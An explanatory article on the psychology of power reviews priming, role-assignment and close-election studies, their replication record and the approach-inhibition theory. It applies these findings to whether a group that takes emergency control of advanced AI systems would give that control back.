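# The psychology of power and the willingness to give it up

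## What power is and what a promise to return it involves

The psychology of power is the study of how control over other people's affairs changes what a person notices, what risks they take and how they explain their conduct. Psychologists have run experiments on the subject since the 1970s, and political scientists have compared politicians in office with those out of it. Willingness to give up power is a narrower question within the field, and an old one in politics, where rulers have taken exceptional powers for an emergency and promised to give them up afterwards.

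A government, a company or a small committee might take sole control of the most capable AI systems to prevent a catastrophe, and promise to return that control once the danger has passed. Whether anyone should believe the promise depends partly on law and force, and partly on how years of control would affect the people who have it.

### Power, sense of power and status

Most psychologists define power by what a person controls. *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), a review of research on rank in organisations, defines it as asymmetric control over valued resources, meaning that one person controls more of what another values than the other controls in return. These resources include punishments and unpleasant duties as well as money or promotion. A manager who picks the staff for a prestigious project has power only over employees who want to work on it, and that power shrinks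 if they can find equally good work elsewhere. Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) similarly define power as a relative capacity to change other people's states by providing or withholding resources or by punishing.

Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, find this definition too narrow because a charismatic leader can, without paying or punishing anyone, get followers to do things they would not otherwise do. They therefore define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, answers that charm and argument work only on the people they persuade, and that getting one's way against anyone else requires control over something they want or fear, even if only approval or information.

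The resource definition is useful for studying whether people give power back because it counts power that nobody is using. Magee and Galinsky stress that power can exist without either side doing anything. By this definition, a ruler who stops issuing orders but keeps the army has shown restraint but has not returned any power.

Sense of power is the feeling of being able to influence others. Researchers measure it with questionnaires such as the Personal Sense of Power Scale, whose German version is the subject of *It's All About Power*. Tost points out that some people feel powerful whatever their position, and that people in strong positions can feel powerless. Status is the respect and esteem a person receives from others. Magee and Galinsky write that the resources behind power belong to the holder (the person or small group that has the power), whereas status exists only in the eyes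 of other people.

Power, status and the sense of power do not always go together, even in an ordinary office. Tost imagines two colleagues, Pat and Sandy. The team respects Pat, who tells Sandy to do something Sandy does not want to do. If Sandy cares about neither Pat's approval nor the team's, Sandy can decline, so Pat has status but no power over Sandy. Pat may still feel influential. The same team might have a new manager who sets everyone's pay but has nobody's respect and believes that nobody listens to her. She would have power, little status and a weak sense of power. If she had promised to give up her position, the promise would concern the pay decisions, so she could break it even if she still felt powerless, and keeping it could gain her respect.

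### How researchers study power

Researchers cannot randomly assign half of a group to control a country and study the effects over ten years, so they use three kinds of substitute for that experiment.

Power priming makes people feel powerful or powerless for a short time. In the usual version, some participants write about a time when they controlled whether another person got something, or were in a position to evaluate someone. Others write about a time when they were the subordinate, or about something dull, such as what they did the day before. Everyone then does the same task, and the experimenter compares the groups. The experimenter assigns the essays at random, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to come from traits that lead people to seek power.

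Nobody in such a study acquires any power, however, so even a sound result concerns only a passing feeling and a choice made minutes later. Sturm and Antonakis also describe the problem of demand effects, in which participants guess what the experimenter hopes to find and act accordingly. Someone who has just written about being in charge and then faces a choice about fairness can guess the topic and may behave as powerful people are supposed to, while someone who wrote about yesterday's errands has no such cue. The difference in their behavior may therefore reflect a shared stereotype of powerful people. Subtler methods, such as seating participants in a high-status person's chair, reduce this problem. Sturm and Antonakis warn, too, that some priming results might not be reproducible.

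Role assignment gives randomly chosen participants real control over others' pay, tasks or evaluation. In *How Power Affects People*, Guinote (2017) traces the method's popularity to the psychologist David Kipnis's studies in the 1970s. In one version she describes, some participants act as managers and receive a fixed payment, while others act as subordinates whose pay depends on the managers' ratings of their work. In another, participants assess internship applicants. The experimenters tell one group that its assessments will count for 30% of the final decision, and the other group that its assessments will not count.

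Economists use a simpler tool, the dictator game, in which one randomly chosen player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. Sturm and Antonakis favour variants of this game because the experimenter can adjust the amount of power, for instance by changing how many people's payments depend on the dictator. The experimenter can also offer an option that enriches the dictator at the group's expense, so that a selfish choice actually harms someone.

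In these experiments the power is real and assigned at random, which makes cause and effect much clearer. But the research budget limits the stakes, and the role ends with the session, so no "manager" has to decide whether to give the power back. Someone with more authority than the manager is also in charge throughout.

Both kinds of experiment often lack a neutral control group. In *Low power individuals in social power research*, Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) examined 399 studies from 153 articles and found that 257 of the studies (64.4%) compared only people high in power with people low in power. A difference between those two groups could come from having power, from lacking it, or from both, yet in more than half of the write-ups the researchers attributed it to high power. These studies therefore may not show how gaining control changes a person, because the effect may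 come from powerlessness.

Researchers also disagree about how far the feeling of power can substitute for actual power in studies. Guinote writes that the various methods generally have similar effects. Tost doubts that a powerful position reliably makes people feel powerful, and cites her own experiment, in which the position and the feeling had different effects on behaviour. Sturm and Antonakis add that matching results would not show that the two are interchangeable, because participants in a priming study could behave like people with real power simply by acting out a stereotype.

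Studies of office-holders avoid the artificiality of laboratory experiments, because managers, mayors and legislators have substantial power for years and their decisions have consequences. But these studies have a selection problem. If people who are easily corrupted are also keener to win office, corrupt officials will be common even if office corrupts nobody. Simply comparing politicians with other citizens therefore can't separate the effect of holding office from differences in who seeks it.

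Researchers try to separate them by comparing what candidates who barely won and candidates who barely lost do afterwards, a method called a regression discontinuity design. Both groups wanted the office, campaigned for it and finished within a few votes of each other, so any later difference between them probably comes from holding it. De la Cuesta and Imai (2016), in *Misunderstandings about the Regression Discontinuity Design in the Study of Close Elections*, explain that the design requires only that, without the effect of office, average outcomes would change smoothly as the vote margin passes through zero. Any sudden jump at that point is then the effect of holding office. Contrary to a common account, the result of a close race need not be as good as random.

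Lotteries offer a way to check the method. *When Can We Trust Regression Discontinuity Design Estimates from Close Elections?* (De Magalhães, Hangartner and colleagues, 2025) used ties in local elections, 463 in Colombia and 1,351 in Finland, that officials broke by drawing lots. The near-loser estimates broadly agreed with the lottery results on whether a candidate ran again. On whether the candidate won again, the conventional calculation suggested a small advantage for winners that did not appear in the lotteries, and a corrected calculation came closer to the lottery result. The design is sound, but its results can depend on how the estimates are calculated.

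Researchers can also apply the near-loser comparison to national leaders. *Incumbency advantage* covers national elections worldwide since 1945, including those in countries where leaders stay on by means other than winning votes. But a near-loser estimate describes people who narrowly won office, and may not hold for a leader who won by a landslide or never stood for election. Many of the officials in such studies also face a scheduled next election and work under rules that someone else enforces.

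### Reading the numbers

Studies measure different things on different scales, so researchers often convert their results into an effect size, d. *Effect Sizes*, a chapter in an online statistics text, defines d as the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average. Suppose that participants who have been managers for an hour stake an average of 56 tokens on a gamble, the others stake an average of 50, and the standard deviation is 12. Then d is (56 − 50) / 12, or 0.5. If the stakes follow a bell curve, the average manager bets more than about 69% of the other group. With a standard deviation of 30, the same six-token difference would give a d of only 0.2, and the groups would overlap almost entirely.

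A confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated so that if the study were repeated many times, a stated share of the resulting ranges (usually 95%) would contain the true value. In the Colombian lotteries, for example, winning a seat changed the chance of winning the next election by an estimated −3 percentage points, with an interval from −9.7 to +3.7, so the data fit a modest loss, a small gain or no effect. Preregistration means researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data, which keeps them from later choosing whichever analysis looks best. Replication means repeating a study with new participants to see whether the result recurs.

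### Emergency control of AI

Suppose a government concludes that a rival is months away from completing an AI system that nobody will be able to control. It takes over the leading laboratories on its territory, moves their models to guarded data centres and uses them to stop anyone else from building equally capable ones. It says the arrangement is temporary. A company with a long technical lead might do something similar by keeping its best system to itself and using it to hold competitors back. A small committee could also do this if several governments had entrusted their systems to it. These are all examples of emergency control of AI, which means exclusive control of the most capable AI systems that the holder takes to prevent a catastrophe and describes as temporary.

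The power is so large because control is exclusive. People who depend on a resource can bargain if they can get it elsewhere, and emergency control is meant to remove that alternative.

Whoever took control would also have judged that a catastrophe was near, thought themselves fit to prevent it and been in a position to act. Even before power had any effect on them, they may differ from people who gained it largely by chance, such as a student assigned power in a laboratory or a councillor who won by three votes.

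A promise to end the arrangement can also be vague. The holder may not name the recipient, and returning control to a national legislature is different from returning it to rival companies or to an international body. The holder may also promise to return control "when the danger has passed" without saying who decides that. A trained AI model is awkward to return because it is a set of files, so the holder can hand over one copy and keep another, along with the staff who know how to run it. Power returns to the people who received the promise only if the holder's advantage over them ends.

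### Four ways the promise can fail

The simplest failure is that the holder stops wanting to keep the promise. Someone who meant it at first may, years later, enjoy making decisions or believe they deserve the position. Evidence about the effects of power is most relevant to this kind of failure, and less so to cases where the holder was lying from the start, because the problem then is who got control.

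A holder of power may also fully intend to leave but sincerely judge that the danger persists. There is no clear signal that an AI catastrophe is no longer possible. The holder probably has better information than anyone outside, and may be right. But outsiders, and perhaps the holder too, will find it hard to distinguish this sincere judgment from attachment to the position, since in both cases the holder says it is too early to leave.

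People who don't love power and understand its dangers can still hold on to it because they fear what will happen after they leave. Emergency measures make enemies, and some of the measures may be illegal. A leader who steps down could face prosecution or revenge, or a successor could use the same AI systems against them. Staying may seem like the only safe choice long after the original reason for taking control has gone.

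All of this matters less if somebody else can force the holder to give up power. A reluctant president leaves when the army and the civil service stop obeying. The promise fails in a fourth way when nobody can force the holder out, and emergency control of AI could by its nature create that situation. If AI systems do the work of officials and soldiers and answer only to the holder, people can no longer stop the holder by refusing orders, and the holder gives up power only by choice.

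## Power priming: the method and its replication record

Power priming is quick and inexpensive, and by the mid-2010s it was one of the most common ways to study power in a laboratory. Many well-known claims about power come from it, including that powerful people overlook what others see and know. Other researchers have since repeated several of the original experiments, usually with more participants, and most of the effects shrank or disappeared.

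### The recall task

Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee introduced the standard method in *From Power to Action* (2003). They reasoned that people's memories of having power are linked to the habits that went with it, and that a reminder can revive those habits even in someone who currently has no power.

In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 32 participants to be managers or subordinates in a Lego-building task. The managers would direct the building, privately evaluate the subordinates and divide a $15 bonus. Before the task began, everyone played one hand of simulated blackjack, holding 16 against a dealer who showed a 10. Taking another card improves a player's chances in that position, although most professional players decline it. Twelve of the 13 managers took the card, compared with 11 of the 19 subordinates. But the experimenters had also told the managers that their answers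 to a leadership questionnaire made them the best suited to the role, and this compliment alone might have made them bolder.

In the other two experiments, participants recalled an experience instead of being assigned a role. These experiments introduced the essay task that became the usual form of power priming. Participants spend a few minutes writing about a time they had power, a time they lacked it or, in the control group, an encounter from the day before. They describe what happened and how they felt, then do a task that appears unrelated to the essay.

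In one of the 2003 experiments, an annoying fan blew on the participants, and those who had written about having power were more likely to do something about it. In another, participants could take from a common fund or give to it, and those who had recalled having power were more likely to do either. Galinsky and colleagues concluded that power promotes action in general, so it can lead to generosity as well as greed.

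Most experimenters also include a manipulation check, usually a question about how powerful the participant felt in the episode. People who have just described being someone's boss naturally say they felt powerful at the time. Their answer shows that they followed the instructions, but the theory depends on whether they feel powerful now, which the question doesn't measure.

### The E on the forehead and the sarcastic e-mail

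In 2006 Galinsky, Magee, Inesi and Gruenfeld used the recall task to study perspective-taking, the ability to work out what another person sees, knows or feels. In their best-known experiment, participants wrote their essays and then drew a capital E on their own foreheads. They could draw it to read correctly from their own point of view, which made it backwards to anyone facing them, or draw it so that an onlooker could read it. Participants who had recalled having power more often drew the backwards E, which the researchers took as a sign that power makes people neglect other points of view.

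For the conference poster *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017) repeated the E task in person and ran adapted versions online with American and British participants. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33. An odds ratio compares the two groups' odds of drawing the letter one way rather than the other, so a value of 1 means that the priming made no difference. The usual conversion to d, which multiplies the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by √3/π (about 0.55), gives an effect of about 0.09, with an interval from about 0.33 in one direction to 0.16 in the other. This result does not support the original claim, but it does not rule out a small effect.

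*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016), the much larger test, repeated Study 2a from the same 2006 paper, not the E task. Participants imagined eating a bad meal with a colleague at a restaurant that the colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then e-mailed the friend to say that the place was marvellous. Participants knew this was sarcasm, but the friend hadn't been there and had only the e-mail to judge by. Participants rated how sincere the message would seem to the friend, and anyone who forgot how little the friend knew would expect the friend to notice the sarcasm.

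In the original study of 42 undergraduates, those who recalled having power gave an average sincerity rating of 3.74, and those who recalled lacking it gave 4.84 (d = 0.77, 95% interval 0.12 to 1.41). Ebersole and colleagues gave the same task to 2,969 people from 20 university participant pools in the United States and Canada and from an online sample. The averages were 3.75 and 3.80, and the effect across sites was d = 0.03 (interval −0.04 to 0.11). Only about one in twenty of the samples showed a statistically significant difference in the original direction.

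The participants who recalled having power gave almost the same average rating in both studies. The results differ because those who recalled lacking power averaged more than a point lower in the replication. The original study probably had only about 20 participants in that group, so a few unusually trusting people could have raised its average.

The original study's small sample also helps explain its large estimate. With two groups of n people each, d equals the t statistic (which measures a difference against the noise in the data) multiplied by √(2/n). If the 42 students split evenly, statistical significance required a t of about 2.02, or a d of 0.62. Any significant effect found in a study of that size must be at least this large, even if the true effect is 0.1. When journals mostly publish significant results, the published estimates from small studies will therefore be too high.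 To have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2, researchers need nearly 400 people per group.

*Many Labs 3* included the power task among a series of other experiments in a session of about half an hour, so a defender of the original result could object that participants may have written their essays carelessly. But the same sessions produced a strong Stroop effect, the well-established finding that people are slower to name the colour of a word when it spells a different colour. Ebersole and colleagues also found that the effect of the priming did not vary with essay length. They had asked the original researchers for materials and advice beforehand.

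### Other attempts

Burgmer and Englich reported in 2012 that people played golf and darts much better after recalling having had power, with effects of 0.71 and 0.73. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015) repeated the golf experiment twice and tested other participants online on tracing a drawing in a mirror. Across 603 people, the effect on motor skill was d = 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.22. Adding the two original experiments raised the estimate to 0.19, with an interval that barely excluded zero. The higher estimate is probably too high, because it includes the two small studies whose reliability was in doubt.

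The golf experiments also cast doubt on whether the essays make people feel more powerful. In the first experiment, raters who did not know the hypothesis scored how much power the essays described, giving the power essays 5.43 out of 8 and the control essays 1.25. But when participants rated how much they had been in charge of the situation, the power group gave 3.53 out of 5 and the control group 3.27. Someone who chatted with a friend the day before may have felt as much in charge as someone who once supervised a shop. Even among participants who had given the expected ratings, those who had felt most in charge did only modestly better at golf. Across the experiments, differences in performance did not match differences in perceived or rated power.

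A preregistered series of experiments on reputational concern (how much people worry about what others think of them) had the same problem. The experiments were designed to test whether feeling powerful reduces this worry and feeling powerless increases it. First, 288 students completed the recall task online. Then 300 British adults completed word fragments, some of them related to dominance or subordination. Neither method changed reputational concern, but neither changed participants' sense of power either, so the experiments could not test the prediction. After the recall task, the high-power group scored 4.50 on a seven-point scale of sense of power, the control group 4.52 and the low-power group 4.64. Haste may be part of the reason, since half of the students spent less than two minutes and twenty seconds reading the instructions and writing the essay. Another possible reason is that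 the questionnaire asked about power in general rather than at that moment.

Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, repeated a 2009 experiment by Lammers, Stoker and Stapel with 295 participants instead of 113. The original experiment compared social power, which is influence over others, with personal power, which is freedom from others' influence. The two had opposite effects on stereotyping but similar effects on behavioural approach, a readiness to pursue goals and rewards. In the replication, social power again produced less stereotyping than personal power, but the effects were considerably smaller and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The replication did not reproduce the effects on behavioural approach.

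*Social and Personal Power*, an invited commentary on the replication, argues that the new results largely support the old ones. It attributes the weak stereotyping result to an unreliable measure and the missing approach effect to a change in the instructions. Both explanations are possible, and more data could test them. The commentary also counts the similar levels of approach under social and personal power as a successful replication. But the levels would also be similar if neither kind of recall had any effect, because both groups would then resemble the control group.

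*From Power to Inaction* also claims that the effect of power on whether people act depends on whether they are ambivalent. Its entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat the study, a student project that did not find the predicted interaction between power and ambivalence. One student project is weak evidence. The atlas's entry for the 2006 paper, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, lists only *Many Labs 3*.

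### Does the memory have to come easily?

Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), who use the recall task themselves, propose a more general explanation for its failures in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*. They suggest that the task works only when the episode comes to mind easily. Someone who quickly remembers being in charge may conclude that they are powerful, while someone who has to search for an example may conclude the opposite. In an earlier experiment, people who had to list twelve examples of their own assertiveness similarly rated themselves as less assertive than people who listed six.

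Lammers and colleagues ran four online experiments. In three of them, participants did the usual recall task, answered a question about something else, and then rated how easily the memory had come. One experiment, with 97 people, measured confidence. Another asked 146 people how quickly they would move out if their landlord asked them to, and counted taking longer as disobedience. The other asked 100 people whether it was acceptable to break the speed limit when late, a question also used in the hypocrisy experiments of 2010. In all three, the difference between the high-power and low-power groups was larger among people who had found the recall easy, and it vanished or tended to reverse among those who had found it hard.

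These results support the recall task less than they may seem to. Average ratings of ease were at least 5 out of 7 in every experiment, so most people had little trouble with the task. If difficulty were the only obstacle, the effect should appear in an ordinary sample. But in the landlord and speeding experiments, the effect was significant only among people who found the task unusually easy, not overall or among those with average ease. Participants also rated ease last, after answering the main question, and people who remember power easily may differ in other ways, such as having more power in their daily lives.

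The fourth experiment dealt with that problem by manipulating ease directly. Lammers and colleagues asked 202 people to write about either two or eight episodes of having or lacking power. With two episodes, the high-power group was much more confident than the low-power group (5.26 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale, d = 1.03). With eight, the difference was only 0.14 points. Lammers and colleagues cite this result against the charge that participants merely act as they think the experimenter wants. They argue that writing about power eight times should make the topic of the study more obvious, yet the effect was weaker. This is a fair point, but people irritated by a tedious task may also be less inclined to do what they think the experimenter wants.

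The experiment is the best evidence for the reply, but it is only partly relevant to the failed replications. In the usual task, people recall one episode, which is closer to the easy version than to the hard one. The experiment also measured how confident people felt, and confidence can change without affecting how they treat others or what risks they take.

Lammers and colleagues suggest that students might struggle to recall having power during final examinations, when their professors have so much control over them. *Many Labs 3* provides a rough check on this suggestion. Ebersole and colleagues designed the project to test whether results change over a semester, and found little evidence that any of the experimental effects did. Ease of recall could therefore explain the null result on perspective-taking only if a large share of the nearly 3,000 participants found recall difficult throughout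 the term. A preregistered replication that measured ease before the outcome would test the reply much better.

### Power posing

Power posing is meant to produce the feeling of power through the body. In 2010 Carney, Cuddy and Yap had people hold an expansive posture associated with high rank. Ranehill and colleagues tested the idea again in 2015 with a large sample of men and women, and found no effect on hormones or on tolerance for risk. Lammers and colleagues point out that participants held the pose for three minutes in the later study and one minute in the original, and that holding a pose for longer might make people feel awkward rather than powerful. They don't claim this explains the failure to replicate.

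A posture could make someone feel powerful without changing their hormones or how much risk they take. Evidence of that feeling would therefore not support the claims about hormones and risk, and the failure of those claims does not show that the feeling is absent. The same distinction applies to the recall task, where a higher confidence rating is sometimes the only result.

### The missing middle group

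Even when a priming result replicates, a study without a neutral group can't show whether power or powerlessness caused the difference. Suppose people who recall having power average 5 on a seven-point scale of selfishness and people who recall lacking it average 3. If a neutral group that recalls neither also averages 3, power has made the first group more selfish. If the neutral group averages 5, power has had no effect and powerlessness has made the second group less selfish.

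Nearly two-thirds of the 399 studies that Schaerer and colleagues reviewed had no control group. Only 68 (17%) compared both the powerful and the powerless with a control group. Another 74 compared just one of them with a control group, and in 71 of these it was the powerful. The reviewers could classify the discussion sections of 242 studies without a control group. In 52.5% of these, researchers attributed the difference between the powerful and the powerless to high power, and in only 6.2% to low power.

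Schaerer and colleagues then ran two experiments to see whether leaving out people of equal power matters. Powerless people were less inclined to take action than powerful ones, as the usual view would predict. But the two groups were equally likely to objectify others, or treat them as tools for reaching a goal. Schaerer and colleagues argue that any unequal relationship encourages people on both sides to think about what they can get from each other, whereas people of equal power have less reason to. If they are right, comparing only high and low power can miss a real effect or assign it to the wrong group.

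This also makes the failed replications harder to interpret. *Many Labs 3* compared high power only with low power, so it would not have detected a change that affected both groups equally. But the 2006 paper claimed a difference between the two groups, and the replication directly tests that claim.

### Which claims survive

Researchers have tested the e-mail task most thoroughly, and the data show that a few minutes of remembering power impairs people's understanding of others very slightly, if at all. The evidence on the E task is thinner. A modest effect remains possible there, but the evidence is too weak to cite the drawing as an established finding about powerful people. Large effects on motor skill look equally doubtful.

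More modest claims about feelings are more likely to hold up. Two of the four experiments by Lammers and colleagues suggest that recalling an episode of having power may briefly raise confidence if the episode comes easily to mind, but independent researchers would need to confirm this in larger samples. The idea that power encourages action is harder to judge because none of these replications repeated the fan or common-fund experiments. However, Mayiwar and Lai found no effect on approach, which counts against a closely related claim.

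The failures of the recall task leave claims based on actual control over other people largely unaffected. If an essay about having power fails to make anyone feel powerful, its failure to change their behaviour is weak evidence about whether deciding other people's pay every day changes a person. Evidence on that question has to come from role assignment and from studies of office-holders, and the 2025 meta-analysis of power's effects is most informative where it separates those methods from priming. The blackjack experiment assigned roles, so the recall task's failures do not count against it. However, it had only 32 participants, and its managers had just heard that they were natural leaders.

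## Power, boldness and risk-taking

The leading theory of why power makes people bolder is the approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed in *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003) and which has guided most research on power since. It concerns the circumstances in which powerful people live, so it applies to a mayor or a manager as much as to a student who has just written an essay.

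### From rewards to action

The theory relies on two systems that psychologists use to explain motivation. The behavioural approach system drives people towards things they want. Guinote describes the behavioural inhibition system as an alarm that interrupts what a person is doing, makes them watchful and causes unpleasant feelings.

According to Keltner and colleagues, powerful people receive more rewards and have more freedom, which activates the approach system. They then pay more attention to possible rewards, feel better and rely more on quick, automatic judgments. Their behaviour becomes disinhibited, meaning that they pause less to consider what might go wrong before they act. In the same account, people with little power face more threats, punishment and constraint. They feel worse, watch for danger and for what others want, think more deliberately and hold back.

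Suppose a department head and a trainee both think of an expensive new project during a meeting. Nobody there can punish the head for a bad idea, so she proposes it at once. The trainee wonders how the head will react, thinks through the objections and perhaps says nothing. According to the theory, this difference comes from their positions, so it would shrink or reverse if they swapped jobs.

The inhibition system may be especially relevant to giving up power. *Avoidant authority* (2023), a paper on organisational power and uncertain decisions, describes a version of the underlying theory in which a separate system handles pure threats, and the inhibition system resolves the conflict when something is both attractive and threatening. Giving up power can be both, since the holder may look forward to keeping a promise but fear the consequences. If power weakens the inhibition system, the holder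 may spend less time on that conflict and follow whichever motive is already stronger.

Guinote agrees that power energises people but disputes that it mainly makes them seek pleasure and reward. In her view, powerful people prioritise their most important goals and pursue them harder, and those goals usually come from their role or their existing inclinations. By this account, someone who took control of AI to prevent a catastrophe would become more devoted to preventing it, but not necessarily to giving up control, which is a goal for later and competes with the daily work of staying in control.

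### What the combined studies show

Tyler Sabey led *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), the larger of two recent meta-analyses of the theory. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to estimate an average effect and how much it varies. The researchers collected 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples with 269,534 participants, an average of about 330 people per sample, which is far more than in the early priming experiments.

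Sabey and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the theory well, although power was more closely related to approach than to inhibition. Power increased attention to rewards more than it reduced attention to threats. Someone who takes control in an emergency might therefore remain alert to the danger that justified doing so, while becoming keener to use their power.

Feelings also accounted for more of power's indirect effect on behaviour than attention or thinking did. *Why power makes people bolder*, a W. P. Carey School of Business article about the work of Sabey, who teaches there, lists pride, happiness and gratitude among the feelings more common in people with power. People without it felt more fear, nervousness and distress. If feelings matter this much, someone who gains power may become bolder even if they reason carefully, because their reasoning starts from a more cheerful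 impression of the situation.

But the order of events is hard to establish from combined correlations. When people report their mood and their sense of power in the same questionnaire, a good mood may have made them feel powerful. Any inflated results from small priming experiments would also raise a meta-analysis's averages.

Boldness can help other people. The W. P. Carey School of Business reports that powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive, take risky decisions and commit sexual harassment. Sabey compares power to caffeine and suggests that it strengthens whatever tendencies a person already has. This mix of good and bad behaviour fits that idea, but it would also appear if power made everyone somewhat more active in every way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure people's tendencies before they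 gained power and check whether these predicted how they changed.

### Actual power and the sense of power

*The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) is a smaller meta-analysis that separates actual power from the sense of power. It combines 261 effects from 154 Chinese and English papers, including dissertations, which are less likely than journal articles to report only successful results. It expresses each effect as a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things have no linear relationship, and corrects the averages for measurement error.

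| Relationship | Effects | Participants | Average correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual power and approach | 39 | 12,599 | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.14) |
| Sense of power and approach | 154 | 35,952 | 0.23 (0.19 to 0.28) |
| Actual power and inhibition | 5 | 2,708 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.15) |
| Sense of power and inhibition | 63 | 14,026 | −0.16 (−0.22 to −0.10) |

The sense of power has a moderate relationship with bold behaviour (a correlation of 0.23, or a d of about 0.48 for two groups of equal size), and actual power has a weak one (a correlation of 0.09, or a d of about 0.19). Results varied widely between studies. Wei and Jiao estimate that the correlation between the sense of power and approach would lie between −0.15 and 0.55 in 80% of settings, so in some settings people who feel powerful are less bold.

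Surprisingly, people with more actual power showed slightly more inhibition. Wei and Jiao explain this by dividing the effect of actual power into an indirect part, which operates through the sense of power, and a direct part. People with more actual power tend to have a stronger sense of power (a correlation of 0.42), and a stronger sense of power goes with less inhibition, which gives an indirect effect of −0.09. The overall correlation between actual power and inhibition in this calculation is about +0.08, so the direct effect must be about +0.17. The same calculation for approach leaves a direct effect close to zero.

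This direct effect towards restraint may not be reliable, because it depends on only five results. A common check for publication bias estimates how many unpublished studies with no effect would be needed to make a result non-significant. By the benchmark Wei and Jiao adopted, that number should be at least 35 for five results, but it was only 15. They say they applied a statistical correction to results that missed the benchmark, and they acknowledge that this part of the analysis may not be robust. The published 80% range for this relationship, 0.16 to 0.55, does not contain the average of 0.09, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

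Another problem is that Wei and Jiao count helping, altruism and other generous behaviour as inhibition, along with silence, withdrawal and compliance. More "inhibition" among people with actual power could therefore mean that they help more rather than that they are more cautious. The analysis also classes role-playing experiments as studies of the sense of power, even though participants in some may control other people's pay. Its evidence on actual power comes mostly from positions in organisations, such as chief executive.

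Wei and Jiao suggest that the direct effect comes from power that people have but do not notice. They did not test this explanation, and senior employees may instead hold back because they have duties, colleagues watch them closely or a board can dismiss them. Neither kind of explanation gives much reason to expect restraint from someone with emergency control of AI. Someone with exclusive control of the most capable systems would surely notice it, and that control might leave no one able to dismiss them.

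The comparison between countries also suggests that constraints matter. Wei and Jiao used an index of power distance, the extent to which people in a society accept that power is unequal. China scores 80 on it and the United States 40. The sense of power was more strongly related to boldness in countries with higher scores, which Wei and Jiao attribute partly to powerful people facing fewer challenges there. The analysis included only 18 countries, so many other differences between them could explain the pattern.

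### Optimism about danger

Powerful people might take more risks because they want the reward more or because they think the danger is smaller. *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) tested the second possibility in five studies. People who generally felt more powerful judged risks more optimistically, and so did people primed to feel powerful. The primed participants were also more willing to have unprotected sex.

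One of the studies presented the options as either gains or losses, since many people gamble more readily to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Power affected risk preferences regardless of the wording. In another study, participants negotiated face to face, and those with a stronger sense of power revealed more about their interests. Sharing this information can help both sides find a better deal, but the other side can also exploit it.

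Anderson and Galinsky found that optimism about the risks, rather than participants' belief in their own abilities, explained the effect of power on risk-taking. The effect was weaker when powerful participants felt responsible. This matters for emergency control, because people who believe they are protecting the world from a catastrophe are likely to feel heavily responsible.

The studies give only limited support for claims about rulers. Three of them used priming, which has a poor record in later replications. The other two measured participants' sense of power without changing it, so some other trait could explain both the confidence and the risk-taking. A press release on Newswise extended the findings to heads of state and chief executives, although the participants were students.

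Attempts to increase risk-taking through posture have mostly failed. FORRT's *Power Posing* lists three replications, of which two failed and one had mixed results. In one of the failed replications, an expansive pose did not affect a gambling decision and made participants feel less powerful.

Bold choices are sometimes right. In the 2003 blackjack experiment, the managers who took another card made the better play. A power holder who has become too cautious to act could also do harm, for example by leaving a faulty AI system running because shutting it down seemed risky. Optimism becomes a problem when it makes the power holder misjudge which choice is safer.

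### Illusory control

In *Illusory Control* (2009), Nathanael Fast, Deborah Gruenfeld, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky argued for a more specific bias, in which power leads people to believe they can influence events that are beyond their control. In one experiment, participants did the recall task and could then win money by predicting the roll of a die, which they could roll themselves or let someone else roll. Those who had recalled having power were more likely to roll it themselves, although this made no difference to their chances. In another experiment, participants in the role of manager also perceived more control than those in the role of subordinate.

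Rolling the die is an ambiguous sign of this belief. Some people may roll it because they enjoy it, or because they have just been reminded that powerful people take charge, without thinking that it improves their odds. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) question a related claim from the 1970s, that having a choice is enough to give people an illusion of control. Their doubts do not refute the 2009 experiments, in which power is supposed to produce the illusion. But they are a good reason to run a large replication that assigns real power and asks participants directly what odds they expect.

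Fast and colleagues concluded that an illusory feeling of control helps explain why powerful people are optimistic. This is hard to reconcile with Anderson and Galinsky's earlier finding that belief in one's own abilities did not explain their results. Both could be correct, because people can feel that events will go their way without thinking themselves especially skilled. A powerful person with that feeling would be hard to correct, since evidence of their past mistakes would not address it.

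### Comparing the risks of keeping and returning control

Someone who took control in an emergency and is considering returning it has to compare the dangers of keeping it and of returning it. If they keep control, their AI systems might fail, a rival might attack, or a member of their own staff might misuse the systems. If they return it, someone else might build the system that they took control to prevent. If they care only about avoiding disaster, they should return control when, for example, the true chance of disaster over the next decade is 6% if they keep it and 4% if they return it.

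General optimism would not change that answer. A holder who halves every risk estimate puts the risk at 3% for keeping control and 2% for returning it, so returning it still looks safer. But the difference has fallen from two percentage points to one, so any other reason for staying, such as enjoyment of the work, needs to be only half as strong to outweigh it.

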